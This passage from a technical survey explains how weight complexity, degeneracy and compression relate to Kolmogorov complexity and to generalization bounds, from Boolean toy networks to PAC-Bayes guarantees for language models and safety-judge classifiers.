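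Shaw and colleagues read this as a possible sign that standard methods for compressing MLPs have poor guarantees. Musat's construction suggests that the problem lies in how the weights are encoded rather than in the MLP. He also stores the program in an MLP matrix, and the number of entries grows almost quadratically with the program's length. But entries that are zero add nothing to the complexity, so it grows close to linearly.

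### Networks that cannot run every program

Most networks in use perform a fixed number of steps for each output, so they can't run every program. For these networks, researchers have compared the smallest weights with measures of complexity weaker than K(f).

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, compares the size of the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that approximates f to within an error ε with a weighted norm of a network's weights. The network is a residual network (ResNet), in which each layer adds its output to its input. The norm counts each weight according to its absolute value times its influence, meaning how fast the network's output changes when the weight changes. Let aᵢ be this product for weight i, and let R be the sum of all the aᵢ.

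We can see why R should limit the size of the circuit by pruning the network at random. For each weight, we draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ, multiply the weight by it and divide by λᵢ. The weight keeps its value on average, but if λᵢ is small, the number is usually 0 and the connection disappears. The expected squared error of the output is roughly Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ, and the expected number of surviving connections is at most Σ λᵢ. Choosing λᵢ = aᵢR/ε² gives a squared error of ε² with at most R²/ε² connections. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, regardless of whether the network started with a million or a billion. This argument ignores how the changes interact, so Jacot's proof uses a more complicated norm that also controls how errors grow from layer to layer.

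To convert a circuit into a ResNet, he replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. Each takes only a few ReLUs.

The proof doesn't show that the two complexities fully agree, because translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. Minimizing the norm might therefore produce a circuit with a million gates when 1,000 would be enough. Jacot shows that there are at most (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T gates, so about 21,500 bits are enough to describe any circuit of 1,000 gates, but a circuit of a million gates could take about 41 million bits. He suspects that the worst case occurs only when the intermediate steps of the computation are very irregular, and he has a much better guarantee for functions composed of smooth steps.

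The norm also depends on how sharply the function changes, which has nothing to do with program length. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs only a tiny circuit. But every ResNet computes a continuous function, so no finite norm can bring its worst error near the jump below a half. Circuit size can also be far larger than K(f), because a short program might go through a loop a billion times, while a circuit can't reuse its gates and may need a new set for each round.

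For a small class of networks that compute logical functions, weights and complexity match exactly. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of clauses joined by OR, where each clause joins variables or their negations by AND. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that correspond one-to-one to such formulas. Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit checks one clause. For "x₁ and not x₂", the weights are 1 and −1 and the bias is 0, so the unit outputs 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the other three inputs. The second layer outputs 1 if any clause holds and 0 otherwise. A negative global sign flips this output.

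Each non-zero weight in the first layer is one variable in the formula. The smallest number of non-zero weights that computes f therefore equals the length of the shortest DNF formula for f (Mingard, 2025, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*). This equality is exact, not just up to a constant or in a limit.

But this length can be far larger than K(f). The parity function outputs 1 when the number of ones among its k inputs is odd. A one-line program computes it for any k, but the shortest DNF lists every odd combination, which takes k·2ᵏ⁻¹ variable occurrences. That is 448 for 7 inputs and more than 10 million for 20. The norm of these weights is therefore large, but K(w) is still small because a short program can print the list of odd combinations.

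*Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2025) covers a much broader class of networks but finds a looser match between the two complexities. The networks use floating-point numbers, can have any pattern of connections and can run for an unlimited time. The size of such a network and the size of an equivalent set of logical rules are polynomially related, so neither needs to be exponentially larger than the other.

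### What the theorems imply for trained weights

These results are all about the best possible weights. For trained weights, they give only an upper bound on the function's complexity, and usually a poor one. For example, if a model has 7 billion weights and none is exactly zero, the address of each weight in Musat's list takes about 33 bits, twice the 16 bits an ordinary file uses for the whole weight. A bound based on the norm is far worse. If p = 2 and δ is 2⁻¹⁶, a typical weight of 0.02 counts as 1.7 million units.

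Weight decay pushes the norm down, but nothing guarantees that it gets near the minimum. For looped transformers, no procedure can always find the minimum. If one could find it for networks that print a given string, the norm of its answer would be a computable lower bound on the string's complexity, and this bound would grow without limit. The argument that K is uncomputable rules out any such bound. For DNF formulas the minimum is computable, but finding it is NP-hard, and for circuits no known method is much better than trying every circuit. Jacot hopes, but hasn't proved, that a suitable norm would let gradient descent find nearly minimal circuits, because his measure of circuit complexity is approximately convex for functions that are hard enough to approximate.

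The theorem about the minimum also doesn't carry over to typical weights. Musat shows that independent random weights in very wide looped transformers don't favour short programs in any simple way. Shaw and colleagues found that standard training on a parity task missed a short solution that they could build by hand.

In very small networks, training sometimes does reach the minimum. Mingard trained the DNF networks on logical functions of 7 variables, using 16 to 96 of the 128 possible inputs as examples. The training method changed weights at random and favoured changes that reduced the error. In some runs it also penalized the norm. In one example, where the target was the parity of 4 of the variables, the network trained without the penalty got 89% of the remaining inputs right. The network trained with the penalty got all of them right, and its weights encoded the eight clauses of the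 shortest formula.

The penalty stopped helping for parities of more than 4 bits. For the parity of all 7 bits, extra examples made the test accuracy worse. Better optimization wouldn't solve this, because the shortest formula that fits the examples then computes the wrong function. Changing one bit flips the parity, so if the correct answer for an unseen input is 0, it is 1 for every input that differs from it by one bit. If one of these neighbours is among the examples, dropping the differing bit from its clause makes the formula shorter, but the clause then also covers the unseen input and gives it the wrong answer.

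## Why do so many random-looking weights compute simple functions?

The best possible weights for a function are a poor guide to the weights that a random draw or a training run produces. Those usually look random, and a file compressor barely shrinks them. But many settings of the weights can compute the same function, a property called degeneracy. If a large share of all settings compute a function, that function has a short description, even if almost none of those settings can be compressed.

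A network small enough to list completely shows why. Two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, feed one ReLU unit, and the network outputs 1 if

a · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) > 0

and 0 otherwise. Each of the four weights is either −1 or 1, so w is a string of 4 bits and there are 16 settings. They compute only six functions:

| Function | Settings | P(f) | −log₂ P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 11 | 11/16 | 0.54 |
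| always 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| neither x₁ nor x₂ | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| x₁ or not x₂ | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| x₂ or not x₁ | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |

"Always 0" is common because a = −1 produces it whatever the other three weights are, which accounts for eight settings. In three more, b and at least one incoming weight are negative, so the unit never switches on.

Since more probable functions should get shorter codewords, we can give "always 0" the codeword 0 and the other five functions 4-bit codewords that start with 1. Describing the function of a randomly drawn network then takes 1.94 bits on average, compared with 4 bits for its weights.

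The message doesn't have to include the table. A decoder that knows the architecture can go through all the settings, run each one on every input, count how often each function appears and build the code from the counts. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, use this argument for any computable map with a finite number of inputs. For a network it gives

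K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(map) + O(1),

where K(map) covers the architecture, the precision of the weights and the distribution we draw them from. For a network of realistic size the decoder would need far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

### Where the other bits go

A network with 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one yes-or-no output has 2,001 weights and biases, which take 32,016 bits at 16 bits per parameter. Its function is just a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, one for each combination of inputs, so nearly all the bits in a random weight file must be irrelevant to the function.

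Suppose the file has n bits and all 2ⁿ settings are equally likely. We can specify a setting by naming its function f, which takes −log₂ P(f) bits, and then giving its position in the list of all settings that compute f, which takes n + log₂ P(f) bits, for a total of n. If one setting in 1,000 computes f, the function accounts for about 10 bits of a 32,016-bit file and the position for the other 32,006. Most positions have no shorter description. By the counting argument for strings, fewer than one in a million of the settings that compute f have a complexity below 31,986 bits.

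Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights use the same accounting, now usually called the bits-back argument. Here the sender uses some bits to choose among the settings that compute f, and the receiver recovers those bits by looking up the chosen setting's position among them. In the toy network, sending "always 0" takes 4 bits, and the receiver recovers log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 of them, so the net description length is 0.54 bits. This is the KL divergence from the earlier formula, with P uniform over all settings and Q uniform over those that compute f.

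The same split also works in the other direction. A program for f and a position in the list are enough to recover w, so, as Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, point out,

K(w | map) ≤ K(f | map) + n + log₂ P(f) + O(1),

where "| map" means that the program gets the map for free. A randomly drawn w almost always has a complexity close to n. Cancelling n on both sides shows that K(f | map) can't be much smaller than −log₂ P(f). For the function of a typical random network, −log₂ P(f) is therefore almost exactly the description length, given the map.

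### What random networks compute

The argument would still hold if every function had the same probability. In the 7-input network, each function would then take 128 bits to describe, and random weights would almost never compute a simple one. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested whether the probabilities are unequal in this network, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew between 10 million and 10 billion weight settings from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, and counted how often each list of 128 answers came up.

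Some functions came up again and again in 10 billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, so the formula has no adjustable numbers. Under this formula, the most common function has a probability of 1.1% and a code length of 6.5 bits, and the millionth most common has a code length of 26 bits. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions and conclude that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is mostly extrapolation, because 10 billion draws can only show about ten orders of magnitude.

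To check that the common functions are simple, they wrote the 128 answers as a string, in numerical order of the inputs, and applied a measure based on the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which underlies many file compressors. The algorithm reads through the string and starts a new "word" whenever it meets a stretch it can't copy from earlier in the string. The estimated complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. In a sample of 100 million draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity. The size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function showed a similar pattern.

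A function can compress well just because nearly all its outputs are the same. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore also trained a smaller network on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones. The network still made more mistakes on targets with higher Lempel–Ziv complexity, so the bias toward simple functions isn't only a bias toward functions with mostly identical outputs.

Even if each simple function is very common, complex functions could still dominate, because their number grows roughly like 2ᴷ with the complexity K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the two effects nearly cancel. They used networks with the same 7 inputs but ten layers of 40 tanh units, and drew 100 million settings of the weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, the total probability of all functions at a given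 complexity was nearly the same at every level. If it were exactly the same at every level from 0 to 128 bits, half of all random networks would compute a function with a description of at most 64 bits, although fewer than one function in 2⁶³ has a description that short.

A slightly weaker bias toward simple functions would let complex ones dominate. If P(f) fell like 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), the total probability at K = 128 would be about 7,000 times the total at K = 0. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by raising σ to 8, which makes tanh networks chaotic, so that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They estimated that the simplest functions were still 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random draws mostly produced complex functions.

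The preference for simple functions therefore depends on the architecture and the starting weights. In ReLU networks, changing σ made hardly any difference. Using more than two hidden layers shifted the distribution towards simpler functions in the ReLU networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues, whereas extra layers push tanh networks with a large σ further into the chaotic regime.

These differences persist after training. Mingard and colleagues trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the examples perfectly. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each of three target functions. With σ = 1, the function the networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. With σ = 8, the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, and when the target was simple, they made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs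 than the σ = 1 networks did. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. Choosing at random among all functions that fit the examples was no better than guessing.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained functions fairly well without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability under random weights by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training examples. This supports the view that, at least in small networks, training picks each function that fits the examples with a probability roughly proportional to the volume of weight settings that compute it. They could not count functions in the same way for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but raising σ again made the random networks' labellings more complex and the trained networks less accurate.

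### When are the most likely outputs simple?

The inequality for K(f) can be turned into a limit on probability. It says that P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f | map)), up to a constant factor. If the map itself has a short description, knowing it hardly helps to describe a complex f, so K(f | map) is close to K(f). In 2018 Dingle and colleagues then replaced the uncomputable K with a compressor's estimate K̃ and obtained the simplicity-bias bound

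P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. They estimate a as the logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest value of K̃, and b as roughly zero. For the 7-input network, if K̃ is at most 160 bits, a is 128/160 = 0.8, so every 10 extra bits of estimated complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of 256.

Replacing K with K̃ is an assumption, and it fails for a map that mostly produces pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but compress poorly. The bound's other conditions are that the map is simple and nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Dingle and colleagues found that the bound worked well for systems as different as RNA folding, a model of the body clock and a model of financial trading.

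A comparison of two maps defined by 32 × 32 matrices shows why a map has to be simple for its common outputs to be simple. In both maps, fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs. These common outputs were simple when the matrix had a short description but not when its entries were random, because a complicated map can send many inputs to complicated outputs. A neural network's architecture takes only a few pages of code, however many weights it has, so the map it defines from weights to functions is simple.

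The bound doesn't say that a map must favour any outputs at all. It says that if it does, the favourites are simple.

### Simple functions that random weights rarely compute

A function computed by a large volume of weights has a short description, but the converse can fail for a fixed network. The converse does hold for a general-purpose computer that runs random programs. If the shortest program for an output x is K bits long, that program comes up with probability 2^(−K), so x has at least that probability. Leonid Levin proved that the probability of x exceeds 2^(−K) by at most a constant factor. A fixed network can't run arbitrary programs, so the shortest program for a function f may have no counterpart among the network's weights.

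For example, a network with no hidden layer can't compute parity, so parity has probability zero even though one line of code describes it. The chaotic tanh networks are a less extreme case. The average probability of a function is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and multiplying this by Mingard and colleagues' factor of 10²⁵ gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the simplest functions. A code based on volume would therefore use about 45 bits for some of the simplest functions.

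RNA folding has many such cases. The letters of the RNA sequence correspond to the weights, and the shape it folds into corresponds to the function. In 2020, Dingle and colleagues compared two shapes of a 15-letter molecule. A compressor assigned both a complexity of 21.4 bits, but one was about 560 times as likely as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form, and only very regular sequences produce it.

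The regularity of these sequences follows from the inequality for K(w | map). Suppose f has a description of 20 bits but a probability of only 2^(−100). Then every w that computes f has a complexity of at most n − 80 bits, plus a constant. Random strings are almost never that compressible. In general, the chance of drawing any function whose probability is at least Δ bits below the bound is at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. Many simple functions may therefore have tiny volumes, but random-looking weights hardly ever compute them. Weights that do compute one must have a pattern, even if no compressor can find it.

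*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) argues that we should by default expect real-world maps to produce some simple outputs that have low probability. For neural networks, this means that a small volume in weight space is no evidence that a function is complex.

Looped transformers can run every program, so one might expect random weights to favour short programs there. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that this doesn't follow from the match between K(f) and the smallest norm. Musat draws all the weights independently from the same distribution, which may change as the network grows, and lets the number of weights d go to infinity. Let μ be the limit of the expected number of non-zero weights. There are two possibilities:

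- If μ is infinite, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed limit goes to zero.
- If μ is finite, almost all the networks never output anything, whatever the input.

For infinite μ, the proof is that the number of non-zero weights rarely falls below half its expected value, and each one adds at least δᵖ to the norm. For finite μ, the non-zero weights are too sparse to connect. The network can produce an output only if some unit has both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output signal. The chance that the network ever outputs a symbol or halts is at most about 2μ²/d. With a billion weights, of which 1,000 are non-zero on average, this bound is about 0.2%.

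Neither possibility gives a useful preference for small-norm networks. But the result for infinite μ doesn't show which functions the large-norm networks compute. Because of degeneracy, these networks could still be biased towards simple functions, as the Boolean networks are. Musat leaves this question open.

### Volume when weights vary continuously

Counting identical functions works for networks with yes-or-no answers, but a language model outputs probabilities, and a small change to almost any weight changes them. With real-valued weights, the settings that give exactly the same probabilities usually have zero volume. The solution is to allow a small error ε and measure the volume V(ε) of all settings whose loss is within ε of the best.

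As ε goes to zero, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Specifying a setting to within ε takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, so each halving of ε adds λ bits, apart from a slowly growing correction. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ for the neighbourhood of one setting, such as the weights that training found.

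Two losses, each with two weights between −1 and 1, show what λ measures. For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. This is a regular model, in which every weight matters and λ is half the number of weights. For w₁², the second weight doesn't affect the loss, so the settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2.

For w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The settings within ε satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. With s = √ε, the area in one quadrant is

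s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/x) dx = s + s ln(1/s),

and the total is 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2, because the region widens near the centre of the cross. The table gives −log₂ of the share of the square that lies within ε.

| Loss | λ | m | Bits for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Bits for ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 20.3 | 40.2 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
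| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a theorem about two-part codes. Suppose n data points come independently from a distribution that the model can represent exactly. There is then a two-part code whose total length exceeds that of the ideal code, built for the true distribution, by only

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

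To construct the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of ε of some grid point. Each grid point gets a codeword of length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), where Vol(W) is the volume of all allowed weights and V(ε) is the volume of the weights that nearly reproduce that grid point. The sender finds the distribution that best fits the data, transmits the codeword for the closest grid point, and then encodes the data using that grid point.

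The remaining choice is ε. Encoding the data with a slightly wrong distribution adds about ε bits per data point, or nε in total. If ε is proportional to 1/n, this total stays constant, and the formula for V(ε) gives the two logarithmic terms. A finer grid would lengthen the codewords without shortening the encoded data much, because even the best-fitting distribution is off by about 1/n. A coarser grid, where ε is g times as large, would shorten the codeword by only about λ log g, while the number of extra bits for the data would grow in proportion to g.

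For a million data points, the leading terms total about 20 bits for w₁² + w₂² and 6 bits for w₁²w₂². In a regular model with a million weights, they would total 10 million bits. If degeneracy reduced λ to 1,000, about 20,000 bits would be enough, although a typical file of such weights would still be full of random digits.

The best trade-off between loss and complexity can also change with the amount of data. Up to smaller terms, the total code length of a solution for n data points is n times its loss plus λ log n. Suppose one solution's λ is 50 lower than another's, but its loss is 0.01 bits higher per data point. The simpler solution gives the shorter code up to about 82,000 data points, and after that the more accurate one does.

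These results apply when n is very large. The O(1) term may be huge for a real network, and the proof assumes every possible outcome has at least some fixed minimum probability. Urdshals and colleagues consider the assumption of independent data a severe weakness for language, though less severe if each long chunk of training text counts as one data point.

Nobody can calculate λ for a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) for the Pythia language models. They sampled weights near the trained ones with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the increase in loss, and multiplied the average L by t. For L = w₁² + w₂², each squared weight averages 1/(2t), so the average L is 1/t and the estimate is 1, the correct λ. In large networks, the estimates depend on t and other settings, and may be far from the true value.

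They also give a less formal argument that links the LLC to quantization. Rounding confines each weight to a small interval, and all d weights together to a small cube. If the cube has the same volume as the region of good settings, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cube with the right volume may not fit inside the region. Take the loss (w₁ − c)², where c is an arbitrary number and both weights lie between 0 and 1. For a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 6.6 bits per weight, or a grid spacing of 0.01. Rounding can then change w₁ by up to 0.005, which raises the loss to as much as 2,500 times the tolerance. An ordinary quantizer would need 12.3 bits for w₁ and would use another 12.3 for w₂, which has no effect on the loss.

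## What do pruning, quantization and coding prove about generalization?

A network that fits into a short file can't have memorised a long list of labels. If it still gets most of its training examples right, it must have learned some pattern, and that pattern will probably hold for new examples. A compression bound uses this idea to guarantee an upper limit on the test error, the share of mistakes on new examples from the same source as the training data.

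The proof starts with a network chosen before anyone looks at the data. Let R be its test error and R̂ its error on n independent training examples. R̂ is the average of n results, each 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so it is usually close to R. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that R exceeds R̂ by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, that bound is about 0.03%.

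The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training selects a network for doing well on these very examples. Among enough networks, some will fit the examples by luck. We therefore need a guarantee that holds for all candidate networks at once. Fix a prefix-free code for networks before seeing the data, and let L be the length of a network's codeword. Allow each network a failure probability of δ·2^(−L), so that networks with short codewords get larger shares. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−L) and solving for t gives

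R ≤ R̂ + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every network in the code, so it holds for whichever one training produces, regardless of the training method.

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has roughly 1.2 million training images. For n = 1.2 million and δ = 0.05, the bound adds about 0.48 to the training error of a 100 kB (800,000-bit) model. If the model gets 20% of the training images wrong, its test error is at most 68%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. For a network with 4 million weights at 4 bits each, or 16 million bits, the bound adds about 2.15. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

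The added term depends mainly on the number of bits per training example, and it stays below 1 only if L is less than about 2.9 bits per example. The confidence level hardly matters, since lowering δ from 5% to one in a million has the same effect as making the model 16 bits longer.

For a network with no training errors, a sharper bound has an even simpler proof. A fixed network with test error R gets all n examples right with probability (1−R)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ·2^(−L) gives, apart from a tiny contribution from δ,

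R ≤ 1 − 2^(−L/n).

A 100 kB model with no training errors would have a test error of at most 37%. Researchers mostly use formulas that also cover the cases in between, such as Olivier Catoni's from 2007. The bounds these formulas give never exceed 100%, so a bound counts as vacuous if it is no better than guessing.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the argument to networks with noisy weights. They replace L ln 2 with KL(Q‖P), where the prior P is a distribution over weights fixed in advance and Q is the distribution after training. This replacement gives the same saving that Hinton and van Camp got from noisy weights.

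### From millions of weights to a few kilobytes

A useful bound requires a short code for a network that still works well. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard compression tools to set most of the weights to zero and sort the rest into groups, with one shared value per group. Their file contains the positions of the non-zero weights, a codebook of the shared values, and a group number for each non-zero weight. Another 72 bits give the length of the file, which makes the code prefix-free. They then added noise to the non-zero weights and subtracted the bits this saves from the code length.

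The positions of the weights that survive pruning can take more space than their values. Suppose 5% of 4 million weights survive. Listing their positions takes about 1.15 million bits, or 5.7 bits per surviving weight, and choosing each one's value from a codebook of 16 takes another 4 bits. The total is about 240 kB, which adds 0.75 to the error bound on ImageNet.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, avoided listing positions by training in a random subspace. Their method has five steps:

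1. A pseudorandom generator produces the D starting weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D.
2. Training adjusts only a list w of d numbers. The network's weights are θ = θ₀ + Pw.
3. Each entry of w is rounded to the nearest value in a small codebook. Training continues with the rounding in place and adjusts the codebook too. Rounding gives no useful slope for training to follow, so the method ignores it when computing the adjustments to w.
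4. Arithmetic coding, a form of entropy coding that doesn't round each codeword to whole bits, compresses the resulting list.
5. The final count includes everything that the decoder needs and that depends on the data.

If the codebook has m values, which occur with frequencies p, the count is at most

d·H(p) + m(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

with d·H(p) and log₂ d rounded up. The first term covers the entries of w, and the second covers the codebook and the frequencies. For example, a network with a million weights might have d = 10,000, m = 7 and H(p) = 2 bits. The code then takes 20,212 bits, or 2.5 kB, plus about 29 bits to state its own length. If the researchers chose d from 16 options after seeing the results, they must add 4 bits for that choice. The software that regenerates θ₀ and P adds nothing, because it was fixed before anyone saw the data.

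The million final weights look random, but the seed and 2.5 kB of data reproduce them exactly. In this example, the matrix P would have ten billion entries, so Lotfi and colleagues build it from two much smaller random matrices.

Increasing d lowers the training error but lengthens the code. Lotfi and colleagues try several values and keep the one with the best bound, so harder tasks end up with longer codes. Even short codes raise the error bound substantially on small datasets. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a 2.5 kB code adds 0.37.

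### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous generalization bound for a deep network with noisy weights by training the weight distribution to minimize the bound itself. The bound on error was 16.1% for a two-class version of MNIST. In 2018 Arora and colleagues measured how well a network withstands noise and proved that a sufficiently stable one has a simpler counterpart with nearly the same performance. Their bound applies to this simpler network, and Zhou and colleagues list it as vacuous for both MNIST and ImageNet.

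Zhou and colleagues then proved the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, an upper bound of 96.5% on the test error. This is a weak guarantee for a network that classifies most images correctly. But random guessing has an error of 99.9%, so the bound proves that the network learned something that carries over to new images. The table compares the two groups' upper bounds on test error, in percent.

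| Dataset | Random guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

For ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues improved the bound by only three points when they kept the prior independent of the data.

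Most of the large improvement in the last column comes from the choice of prior. Fitting the prior to one part of the training data and computing the bound on the rest is legitimate, but the prior is then already a good network. Lotfi and colleagues took such a network without further training and applied Hoeffding's inequality to its error on the remaining data. The resulting bound matched or beat those that earlier researchers had obtained with data-dependent priors. A bound with a data-dependent prior is mainly a test on held-out data, and it doesn't explain why the network generalizes.

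The bounds with a fixed prior are weaker but more informative. Lotfi and colleagues found that their bound got worse when they shuffled the pixels of the images, which destroys the structure that image networks rely on. It improved when training started from a network pretrained on other images and, for rotated digits, when the architecture treated all rotations of an image alike. In each case, the bound improved or worsened along with the actual performance.

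### Language models with a fraction of a bit per token

The tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document depend on each other, so a standard bound has to count whole documents as examples. Modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) still proved a non-vacuous document-level bound, but according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), it required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

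Later that year Lotfi and colleagues switched to counting tokens by changing what the bound guarantees. They take the text before each training token as given and ask what the model's expected loss would be if that token were drawn again. Given that text, the actual loss minus this expected loss is zero on average. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, can bound the average of these differences even when the tokens aren't independent.

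Another difficulty is that the loss, −ln p, has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token almost no probability. The solution is to mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over all V tokens in the vocabulary, which keeps the loss at or below ln(V/α).

Finzi and colleagues improved the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. For a model with N weights at b bits each and D training tokens, they proved that

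expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap,

where C = (N/D)·b·ln 2, plus a negligible term for the confidence level. C is the model's code length per training token, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The factor ln V is the loss from random guessing. Σ measures how far the loss on individual tokens strays from the loss that the model's own probabilities predict. The term √(2C) is the price of mixing in uniform guesses, and the quantization gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

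Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with 3 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is then about 1/9, and the four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1 nats, which total 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. Losses of 2, 3.8 and 11 nats correspond to choosing among about 7, 45 and 50,000 equally likely tokens. With Azuma's inequality, the leading term alone would be about 2.6 nats instead of 1.2.

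Finzi and colleagues also computed the bound for Pythia models with 70 million or more weights, quantized to 4 bits. They left out the largest, with 12 billion weights, because its quantization failed. The bound improved as the models grew because the training loss, the variation in the loss and the quantization gap all decreased. The two largest added terms stayed the same because the number of bits per token was fixed. They expect this number could fall too, because larger models tolerate coarser rounding and because a prequential code gives a description that grows more slowly than the number of weights.

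The guarantee covers next-token prediction after passages from the training text. It doesn't extend to entirely new documents or to the quality of the text the model writes.

### Eighty bits on top of eight billion weights

The tightest recent bounds are for small changes to existing models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) deals with language models that classify prompts or other models' responses as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues start with a model already trained to do this, freeze its weights and fine-tune it by training a few extra parameters.

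LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each large weight matrix. On the largest dataset, the compressed LoRA updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and the bounds for LoRA were vacuous in every experiment. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer, which scales a fixed random change to the layer's weight matrices.

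For Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers, these 32 numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses one scale for all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits. The full code also includes the random seed, its own length and the choice of settings.

If the full code takes about 100 bits, the simple Hoeffding version of the bound adds 0.21 with 792 examples and 0.011 with 300,567. The next table uses Catoni's formula and gives results for Qwen3Guard 8B, another model of similar size.

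| Dataset | Training examples | LoRA test error (bound vacuous) | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

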